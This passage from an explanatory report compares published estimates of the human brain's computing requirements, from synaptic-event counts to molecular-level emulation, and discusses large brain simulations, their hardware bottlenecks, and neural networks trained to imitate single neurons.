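The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead divide time into steps, often of one millisecond, and update every synapse at every step. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a single operation per update, this takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, at least a thousand times more than counting only arriving spikes at the rates above. Carlsmith saw the idle updates as an engineering problem that better hardware could avoid, but he acknowledged that much of his result depends on leaving them out.

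### Low, middle and high cases

The low and high cases below use the ends of Carlsmith's ranges. The middle case uses a synapse count close to the result of the density calculation, and values near the middle of the other two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Case | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per event | B, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
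| Middle | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 10 | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

The number of operations per event, c, adds the most uncertainty to B. If the other inputs stay at their middle values, the full range of c moves B from 9 × 10¹³ to 9 × 10¹⁵, a factor of 100. The full range of synapse counts moves B from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵, a factor of 10, and so does the full range of firing rates. Better microscopes and electrodes could narrow the ranges for synapse counts and firing rates, but c would remain a matter of judgement.

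The firing rate would affect the estimate about as much as c does if the experts' higher figures were right. An average of 10 spikes per second would raise the middle case to 3 × 10¹⁶ and the high case to 10¹⁸.

### Published estimates

People have published versions of this calculation for decades. Besides Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar, they include the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) uses a spike count as one of two ways to estimate the brain's computing power. The last column of the table shows every estimate recalculated with an average of one spike per second.

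| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per event | Published result | At 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1/64 | 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | about 50 | 6 × 10¹⁶ or more | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
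| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Ma and Guo, 2025, spike count | 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |

Freitas's and Bostrom's units are not really the same. Freitas treated each synaptic event as one bit and divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers of the time handled 64 bits at once. Bostrom gave each signal five bits and counted every bit as an operation, so the same event counts for 320 times as much in his estimate as in Freitas's. Bostrom also rounded his total down from 2.5 × 10¹⁷, the product of his inputs.

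Using the same firing rate lowers most of the estimates considerably, but it doesn't bring them much closer together. Even without Freitas's, they differ by a factor of more than 100. The remaining disagreement is about the number of synapses and the work done at each one.

Ma and Guo are better known for a higher figure, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which doesn't come from counting spikes. They first estimated that the brain could store about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes in repeating patterns of neural activity. They then assumed that the brain goes through all of this memory every 50 milliseconds, and that one operation uses three 64-bit numbers (two inputs and an output). Converting bytes to bits gives

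(7.5 × 10¹⁸ × 8) ÷ (3 × 64 × 0.05) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The storage figure is the weak point. Ma and Guo calculated it by treating spikes as distinguishable if their timing differed by the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. A spike lasts around a millisecond, and nothing suggests that a cell can use differences anywhere near that small. They also assumed an elaborate arrangement of groups of neurons nested within larger groups. Their more conservative arrangement stores 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes, and the same formula then gives 7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 900 times less than the headline figure. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence that older estimates were too low.

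In their spike count, they mistakenly assume that every neuron in the brain fires as fast as it physically can. The rates they use, 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, come from the shortest possible interval between two spikes. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same method gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵.

### Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second

Kurzweil made a milder version of the same mistake. His figure of 200 calculations per second corresponds to the five-millisecond "reset time" he gave in a later version of the estimate. A connection that needs five milliseconds to recover can act at most 200 times per second. Kurzweil multiplied this maximum by all 100 trillion connections, as if each one always acted at that rate.

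With an average of one spike per second, his total becomes

10¹⁴ × 1 = 10¹⁴ calculations per second,

which is 200 times lower than his 2 × 10¹⁶. Lennie's 0.16 would make it 1.6 × 10¹³, and even a rate of 10 would give only 10¹⁵.

The fair equivalent of a chip's rated speed is the most activity the whole brain could sustain, which on Lennie's figures is not far above its ordinary average. A chip's rating describes what it can do when fully busy, and a chip can run most of its arithmetic units at once, at least for a while. The brain has far too little energy to run all its synapses at 200 events per second, so the fact that computer speeds are maximums too doesn't justify Kurzweil's use of that rate.

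A better defence is to read the 200 as time steps per second. If the absence of a spike also carries information, a simulation might have to check every connection every five milliseconds, which would take 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil's description of the brain's connections as "computing" 200 times per second allows this reading. But his figure then applies to only one way of simulating a brain, and a program that skipped the idle connections would need far fewer calculations.

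Correcting the firing rate greatly reduces the capacity gap. For a personal computer of 1,000 MIPS, the gap is 20 million-fold with Kurzweil's original total, 100,000-fold with one spike per second, and 16,000-fold with Lennie's average rate. With Kurzweil's count of connections and a realistic firing rate, the million-fold claim was therefore too high for an ordinary PC in 1999.

### Carlsmith's estimate

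Carlsmith started from the same formula but considered what else a working model of the brain would have to compute. He separately estimated the computation needed for synaptic events, for determining whether each neuron fires, and for learning. His estimate for synaptic events is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the range from the low case to the high case.

Firing decisions might seem negligible, since the brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons. But a model may have to work out whether a neuron fires at every time step, while each synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives. A thousand steps per second, compared with one spike or fewer, can cancel out the difference in numbers. For 10¹¹ neurons, Carlsmith considered three levels:

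- The simple threshold function of an artificial neural network, computed every 10 milliseconds, needs 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- A compact spiking model by Izhikevich, at 13 operations per millisecond, needs about 10¹⁵.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the ion currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond and needs about 10¹⁷.

He regarded the Izhikevich model as a decent default and the Hodgkin–Huxley model as probably excessive. All three compute estimates depend on the time steps. Sarpeshkar's estimate also used a Hodgkin–Huxley model, but apparently ran it for only one millisecond per spike. At five spikes per second, this takes 1/200 of the computation needed to run the same model continuously.

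For learning, Carlsmith allowed from less than one to 100 operations per synaptic event, which again comes to 10¹⁷ at most. Part of his reasoning was that many of the changes involved are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Known learning rules also tend to require few operations. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it takes perhaps three to five operations per update, and gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model that gives each synapse several interacting variables might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

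Energy use weakly supports the same conclusion. More than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, so if computation is proportional to energy use, adding learning should less than double the total. Carlsmith still considered learning one of his largest uncertainties. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, thought the brain might learn by adjusting ion channels as well as synapses, and it has far more channels than synapses.

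He judged that slower chemical signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells did not add much to the total, but that complex processing inside dendrites might raise it. The three budgets add up to between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he thought that was too precise for such rough numbers and kept the range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

His headline estimate is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. This is in the middle of this range, although it also draws on other methods. He put the probability that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. These probabilities express his own confidence, not the output of a statistical model. They also leave a great deal of uncertainty, since 10²¹ is a million times 10¹⁵.

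Carlsmith acknowledged that the field has no consensus on the question and that his experts were not a representative sample. They were people who were willing to discuss the subject, had been recommended by other experts, or had some professional connection to his circle, and he thought this probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. Several experts also admitted that opinions on the matter, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition a person trained in, or wanting their own research to be important.

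### Agreement among the estimates

Several published estimates fall within a factor of ten of 10¹⁶. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ as the range in the literature and uses 10¹⁶ as the capacity of one brain, which it treats as accurate to within a factor of ten. This agreement does not by itself confirm the figure, because a range of published estimates is a fair measure of uncertainty only if their errors are at least partly independent.

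The errors in these estimates are mostly not independent. Carlsmith observed that nearly all the estimates assume that a spike crossing a synapse is the right thing to count and is worth a small, fixed number of operations. If that assumption is wrong, so is every estimate that relies on it. Carlsmith acknowledged a similar problem with his own budgets, whose three matching ranges are not separate findings. He began with one operation per event, added a margin of 10 to 100, and then noted that various models of firing and learning would fit inside it.

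Estimates can also share inputs, such as the unsourced figure of 100 billion neurons. Neuroscientists widely accepted that the brain had ten non-neuronal cells for every neuron, until better counts put the ratio at about one to one.

Agreement between two estimates can mean little, because differences in their assumptions can cancel out. Merkle's estimate of 10¹⁶ and Kurzweil's of 2 × 10¹⁶ differ by only a factor of two, but Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil, and Kurzweil assumed a rate 20 times as high as Merkle's.

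## How the estimate grows with the level of detail

Estimates that count spikes at synapses are fairly low because they leave out most of what happens inside a cell. A model that represents the currents in a neuron, or the molecules that control them, has many more parts to update. Its cost is

B = N × k × r

where N is the number of entities, k is the number of operations it takes to update one entity once, and r is the number of time steps per second. An entity is the smallest part that the model represents, such as a neuron, a segment of a neuron, a synapse or a molecule. More detail usually raises N and r together, since small parts are numerous and tend to change quickly. This is why the estimates climb so steeply.

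### From point neurons to compartments

The cheapest spiking models treat a neuron as a point, a single unit that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. In the "leaky integrate-and-fire" version, the unit's voltage drifts back towards a resting value between inputs. Carlsmith takes the cost from a 2004 comparison by Izhikevich, who put models of this type at roughly 5 to 13 operations per millisecond. For 10¹¹ neurons at the lower figure,

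10¹¹ × 5 × 1,000 = 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ion currents, also has no spatial structure, but its 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond come to

10¹¹ × 120 × 10,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

That is 240 times as much. A factor of 24 comes from the extra operations and a factor of 10 from the shorter steps.

A compartmental model divides the neuron into segments and computes the voltage and currents in each. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, use a neuron with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments as their example of moderate complexity. If each compartment costs as much as a whole Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, N becomes 5 × 10¹¹ and

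5 × 10¹¹ × 120 × 10,000 = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,

ignoring the arithmetic that links neighbouring compartments. The survey warns that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500, the total would be 6 × 10¹⁹.

Carlsmith lists a far higher figure, about 10²⁴ FLOP/s, for a brain made of neurons as detailed as a 2011 model of one large cortical cell by Hay and colleagues. An artificial neural network that imitates such a cell uses about 10⁷ operations per millisecond and reportedly runs about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed model, so he multiplied the network's figure by roughly a thousand and added a question mark to the result. At that rate, each neuron would need as much arithmetic as 8 million Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which seems too much for a few hundred compartments, even if each one takes a lot of computation. More likely, the detailed model ran slower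 because its program used its hardware much less efficiently than the network did.

The time step can change the estimate as much as the level of biological detail does. Under some conditions, networks of integrate-and-fire neurons behave correctly only with steps of about 0.001 milliseconds, though some modellers get useful results with steps of one millisecond. Making the step a thousand times shorter raises the point-neuron total from 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is four times the Hodgkin–Huxley total.

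All these totals cover only neurons. Updating 10¹⁵ synapses at every Hodgkin–Huxley step, with one operation per synapse, would add 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that "event-driven" updating, which skips idle synapses, lowers the total by several orders of magnitude, even if five-compartment neurons still update at every step. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons themselves are hard to run this way because their currents change continuously. The reduction is also smaller in dense networks that spike a lot, because tracking the events adds computation of its own.

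### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels

In 2008 the researcher Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of brain emulation at levels of detail from groups of neurons down to single molecules. A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's activity and behaviour from its structure, so it has to meet a stricter standard than task performance. Carlsmith and AI Impacts quote these figures from their report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*:

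- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for populations of neurons, without individual spikes
- 10¹⁸ for spiking networks, with individual neurons and synapses
- 10²² for electrophysiology, meaning the voltages and ion currents within each neuron
- 10²⁵ for the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of small molecules in the cell
- 10²⁷ for the states of protein complexes
- 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules

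Carlsmith found that the figure for spiking networks does not fit the method in the rest of the chart. The inputs at that level are 10¹⁵ entities (the upper end of the usual range for synapses), 10 operations per entity and 1,000 time steps per second, and

10¹⁵ × 10 × 1,000 = 10¹⁹.

The factor of ten matters even though he thought the chart was very rough. The fastest supercomputers now perform between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so whether one of them is fast enough for this level depends on which figure is correct.

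The levels also don't match the operation counts for single neurons well. A brain of five-compartment neurons would need 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than the roadmap's figure for simple spiking networks, because the roadmap counts operations for every synapse at every time step. The next level's 10²² FLOP/s, divided among 10¹¹ neurons, is 10¹¹ FLOP/s each, enough for about 80,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. Few modellers would want that many. So much of the gap between these two levels comes from how finely Sandberg and Bostrom chose to divide the cell and the time steps. A more efficient model of the same currents could need thousands of times less computation.

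The figure for single molecules is 10¹⁶ times the one for protein complexes. Simulations of individual atoms give some idea of why. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these simulations typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at most on special hardware, whereas an ion channel often takes milliseconds or longer to open. They consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They quote the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which leaves out the single-molecule level.

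Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants in a 2007 workshop which level would be adequate, and the consensus seemed to lie between spiking networks and the metabolome. The estimates for those two levels still differ by a factor of ten million, and the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. The roadmap's projected dates also depended heavily on the level. For a supercomputer costing $1 million, the earliest year was 2019 for spiking networks, 2033 for electrophysiology and 2044 for the metabolome. For commodity computers at the same price, the years were 2042, 2068 and 2087.

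### High estimates from dendrites, proteins and microtubules

Several estimates are far above the usual 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s because they count something smaller than a synaptic event. Kurzweil published one in 2005, alongside his better-known estimate of 10¹⁶. He wanted an upper limit for simulating a particular person's personality, so he allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to cover the way signals interact in the dendrites. With about 10¹⁶ events per second, this gives 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

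Carlsmith has a simple example that helps in judging the allowance for dendrites. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and assume that an addition costs one operation and a threshold-like function costs ten. A point neuron that reads every input at each time step needs 1,010 operations. If the inputs first go to ten dendritic branches, each with its own threshold-like function, the neuron needs

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations,

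only 11% more. A dendrite branches like a tree, so it cannot have more of these functions than inputs, and the cost can rise at most about elevenfold.

The result is very different if the program skips silent inputs. At one spike per second per input, only one spike reaches the neuron in a typical millisecond, and a point neuron needs about 11 operations to handle it. A hundred branches that recalculate every millisecond would add about 1,100 operations, so the neuron would need about 100 times as many. That is close to Kurzweil's 1,000 calculations per event, so his allowance is not absurd. The larger problem is again his rate of 200 events per second. At one event per second, the total would be 10¹⁷, a hundredth of his figure.

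In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that Kurzweil's neuroscience was out of date and estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s. His main reason was the dendritic spike, an electrical pulse that begins in a dendrite and can change how neighbouring branches respond. He thought this made a single neuron comparable to a convolutional network, a type of artificial network commonly used to recognise images. He left out proteins and genes, so he called his result a lower bound.

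The comparison with convolutional networks doesn't determine a number, since such a network can be almost any size. Dettmers's inputs are also inconsistent. He gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, but puts three quarters of its 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum, with 25,000 synapses each. The cerebellum alone would then have 1.6 × 10¹⁵ synapses, 160 times his total for the whole brain. He also attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, even though he assigns almost all of its important functions to the cerebrum. If he is right about that, most of the 10²¹ has little to do with the abilities people usually mean when they compare brains with computers.

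The philosopher Paul Thagard estimated 10²¹ calculations per second in 2002 by treating each protein as a processor. He multiplied a billion proteins per neuron by 100 billion neurons and gave the result as 10¹⁷. The correct product is 10²⁰, so his final figure implies ten calculations per protein per second. The physicist Jack Tuszynski reached 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2006 from microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape. Each tube consists of paired units, and he counted four possible states for the tails of a pair, at least four for an electron inside it and at least two for a chemical reaction that releases energy, which gives 32 states per pair.

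It is probably a coincidence that three such different methods all lead to 10²¹. Thagard and Tuszynski mainly show how many small parts a brain has. Their totals matter for task performance only if the brain uses those parts to compute.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram has given two figures that are even further apart. A 2012 article cited him as estimating that a very detailed brain simulation would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In a 2018 video, he estimated 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for a real-time molecular simulation. The second figure is 400 billion times the first, and works out to 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or four V100 chips, for each of the 10¹⁵ synapses he assumed. Both estimates could be reasonable, because they are for different models.

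### One machine at every level

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The table divides each estimate for the brain by this speed.

| What the estimate counts | Brain, operations per second | Capacity gap to El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, without synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0003 |
| Populations of neurons (roadmap) | 10¹⁵ | 0.0006 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, without synapses | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.07 |
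| Five-compartment neurons, without synapses | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 |
| Spiking networks (roadmap, as published) | 10¹⁸ | 0.6 |
| Spiking networks (roadmap, recalculated) | 10¹⁹ | 6 |
| Interactions in dendrites (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10¹⁹ | 6 |
| Dendritic spikes (Dettmers), proteins (Thagard) or microtubules (Tuszynski) | 10²¹ | 600 |
| Electrophysiology (roadmap) | 10²² | 6,000 |
| Metabolome (roadmap) | 10²⁵ | 6 million |
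| Protein complexes (roadmap) | 10²⁷ | 600 million |
| Molecules (Markram, 2018) | 4 × 10²⁹ | 200 billion |
| Single molecules (roadmap) | 10⁴³ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

El Capitan is more than a thousand times faster than needed for a model of neuron populations, but several million times too slow for one that includes metabolites. The gap is exactly a million if the brain estimate is 1.74 × 10²⁴, which is between the levels of electrophysiology and the metabolome. For a single V100, which is about 17,000 times slower than El Capitan, the gap is a million at 10²⁰, between spiking networks and electrophysiology. The claim that computers are a million times simpler than the brain could therefore be right for either machine, but at a different level of detail for each.

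### What large simulations have needed

Researchers who have run large brain simulations have also estimated what simulating a human brain in real time would require. In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described IBM's simulator C2, which updated neurons at every time step, for example once per millisecond, and synapses only when spikes arrived. They estimated that a real-time simulation of a human brain would need more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In the same year, a journalist cited Dharmendra Modha, a member of the team, as saying that a computer comparable to the brain would need 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, at least 25 times less. Izhikevich put the real-time requirement at about a million processors running at 384 GHz each, or 3.8 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles per second in total, which is between the two IBM figures.

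Later teams reached the number of neurons in a human brain by keeping each neuron simple. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two examples, a 2021 simulation of the cerebellum by Yamazaki and colleagues on Japan's K computer and a 2024 whole-brain simulation by Lu and colleagues on a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs). *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a run with more than twice as many synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of much less tissue, 32 patches of macaque cortex involved in vision, but at a natural density of neurons and synapses. Also in 2025, Kuriyama and colleagues used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with biophysical neurons, which are far more detailed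 than point neurons.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 times slower than real time |
| Human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower than real time |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Point | 32 GPUs | About 15 times slower than real time |
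| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |

The last two rows give a rough idea of how much more computation a detailed model uses in practice. Fugaku performed about 800 million operations per second for each biophysical neuron, about 2,900 times the 280,000 or so that LineShine performed for each point neuron. These rates are per second of machine time, so the ratio per second of simulated time would be different if one simulation ran closer to real time than the other. At Fugaku's rate per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 40 times El Capitan's speed. If the mouse simulation ran slower than real time, simulating a human brain in real time would need even more.

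None of these runs emulates a particular person's brain. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each region contains and how strongly the regions connect, then chose the individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, so the model can't learn. The researchers left learning out because they considered the biological evidence too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain. Lu and colleagues also relied on scans, and gave each neuron an average of about 560 synapses, well below the usual estimates of 1,000 to 10,000.

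Firing rate affected run time in Lu and colleagues' tests less than an estimate based on synaptic events would suggest. They tested rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second. The number of spikes rose more than fourfold across this range, but the slowest run took less than twice as long as the fastest. Much of the computation evidently did not depend on the number of spikes.

### Why memory and communication limit them

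The K computer's rated speed of 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s should have been about enough to run the cerebellum simulation in real time. At 40 operations per millisecond, the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for integrate-and-fire neurons, 68 billion neurons need 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each of the 5.4 trillion synapses receives ten spikes per second, and each spike takes a generous 100 operations, the synapses add 5.4 × 10¹⁵. The total is about 8 × 10¹⁵, yet the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. An error in this rough count is unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred.

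Feng and colleagues sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on LineShine nodes with a combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸, or 1.1% of their arithmetic capacity. Most of the shortfall was probably due to the time spent moving data. When a neuron fires, the computer has to find its thousands of synapses, read where each one leads and how strong it is, and send the signal on, often to another processor. The arithmetic for each synapse may be a single addition.

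The imbalance has grown because engineers have improved arithmetic much faster than the other parts of a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that peak FLOP/s has grown about 3 times every two years, compared with 1.6 times for the speed of reading memory and 1.4 times for the connections between chips. At those rates, over twenty years arithmetic would improve by a factor of roughly 59,000, memory reading by 110 and connections by 29. The amount of memory has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan has 42,400 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading machine of 2004, but only 540 times its memory.

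Memory becomes a problem at the scale of a mouse brain. The survey estimates that simulating one takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern GPU can manage, and one to two terabytes of memory. The largest GPUs in the survey hold 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need four to seven of them just to store the model, and would have to pass spikes between them. Golosio and colleagues had to give each of their 32 patches of macaque cortex its own GPU for the same reason.

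If a human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, even El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would provide only 5.4 bytes for each. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, so the address of the receiving neuron would use most of that space and leave little for the synapse's strength and delay. Numbering the neurons separately on each node would shorten the addresses. With 10¹⁴ synapses, there would be 54 bytes for each.

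Feng and colleagues got around the shortage by regenerating a neuron's connections from the same random seed whenever it fires, instead of storing its synapses, much as Izhikevich's program regenerated its anatomy. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original amount. The method works only because the synapses are random and fixed. A model that learned would have to record every change, and an emulation would have to store the connections of an actual brain.

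Supercomputer networks also handle spikes inefficiently. The average message in the LineShine simulation was 357 bytes, but the connections between nodes work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent separately, such messages would use about 4% of the available bandwidth. Feng and colleagues bundled messages heading in the same direction. Because a real signal takes time to travel along an axon, they could also send some spikes before the receiving neurons needed them. These changes improved the program's overall performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication software.

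Golosio and colleagues likewise name communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons, whether the nodes use GPUs or ordinary processors. Compartmental models do more arithmetic for every spike they send, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which memory bandwidth and communication delays were important bottlenecks for those models too, particularly when each neuron had many inputs.

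Larger machines will help with some of this. Golosio and colleagues have run networks with about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on up to 1,024 GPUs. They calculate that their method could handle a network about the size of a human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on the European supercomputer JUPITER. Another option is neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by keeping memory next to the processing units and computing only when spikes arrive. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such systems to match the brain's neurons, but nearly 800 to match even the low estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses.

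The capacity gap compares only arithmetic, so it doesn't reflect these limits. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre and was probably a few decades away. It expected that even with far more computing power, scientists would still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and chemistry.

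## Evidence on how much neural detail matters

The estimate for the brain can change by many orders of magnitude depending on how much neural detail it includes, so it matters which details the brain's abilities depend on. Carlsmith's rule was that a process inside a cell can matter to task performance only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could therefore replace the cell, even if it left out most of the chemistry. Researchers can test this by building simpler models of a neuron or a circuit and checking whether they produce the right signals.

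The rule doesn't guarantee that an adequate model will need little computation. A neuron's output carries little information, roughly one spike or no spike in each millisecond, but such an output can still take a lot of computation to produce. For example, a computer might need a week to test whether a huge number is prime, even though the answer is just yes or no.

### Imitating a single cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) ran the best-known test, described in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, which the journal Neuron published in 2021. They started with Hay and colleagues' detailed model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the large neurons of the cortex. The model has 12 kinds of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. They fed it random spikes, equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses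 receiving four. Then they trained artificial networks to predict, from the recent input spikes alone, the cell's voltage and whether it would fire in a given millisecond.

They first did the same with an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The pyramidal cell was much harder to fit. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, however deep or wide they were. A good fit required a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each. This type of network applies the same learned filters at every moment to a window of recent input.

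Beniaguev and colleagues scored spike predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network gives a higher spike forecast to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911 and also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

An AUC of 0.9911 still leaves room for many false alarms relative to real spikes, because the cell fired only about once per second and was silent in about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. To turn predictions into spikes, the researchers chose a threshold that gave false alarms in 0.2% of silent milliseconds, or about two per second, twice the cell's real firing rate. Many of these may be near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond early counts as both a false alarm and a missed spike. Whether such errors matter depends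 on how sensitive the rest of the brain is to exact spike times, which the experiment didn't test.

They then removed one component, the NMDA receptor. This channel at excitatory synapses passes much more current when the surrounding membrane is already excited, so the effect of one synapse depends on how active nearby synapses are. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the cell lacked this receptor and received more input spikes to keep it firing at the same rate, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well, with an AUC of 0.9913.

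Without NMDA receptors, the cell still had its branching dendrites and a dozen kinds of ion channel. Those features mattered somewhat, since a single hidden unit could not imitate the cell. But most of the difficulty of imitating the full cell came from the NMDA receptors, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to leave out most of the biophysics and add back the few parts that matter.

### Smaller imitators of the same cell

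Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their network's size was only an upper bound on the cell's complexity, because a better-designed network might be much smaller. They released their data so that others could look for one.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a smaller model, the ELM neuron. It keeps a small set of internal memories that fade at different rates, and at each time step a small network updates them by combining them with the new input. The ELM neuron matched the earlier standard of accuracy with about 53,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, while the convolutional network had needed about 10 million.

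A second version, called "Branch-ELM", used the shape of the cell. It added up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite and passed only the totals to the small network. It needed 8,104 parameters, and one variant met the standard with 5,329. Performance fell when the researchers assigned inputs to the wrong branches, so the saving depended on the cell's anatomy.

The effect on a whole-brain estimate is large. Suppose that a network performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter in each millisecond, and that a computer runs one copy for each of 10¹¹ neurons. The 10 million parameters of the convolutional network then give

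10⁷ × 2 × 1,000 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

| Imitator of the same cell | Parameters | Implied total for 10¹¹ neurons, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 2 × 10²¹ |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Every row models the same cell, but the total falls by a factor of more than 1,000. Even the lowest figure is probably too high, because the vast majority of neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with only a few inputs. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex need a Branch-ELM each, the total is 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, not far above the top of Carlsmith's range.

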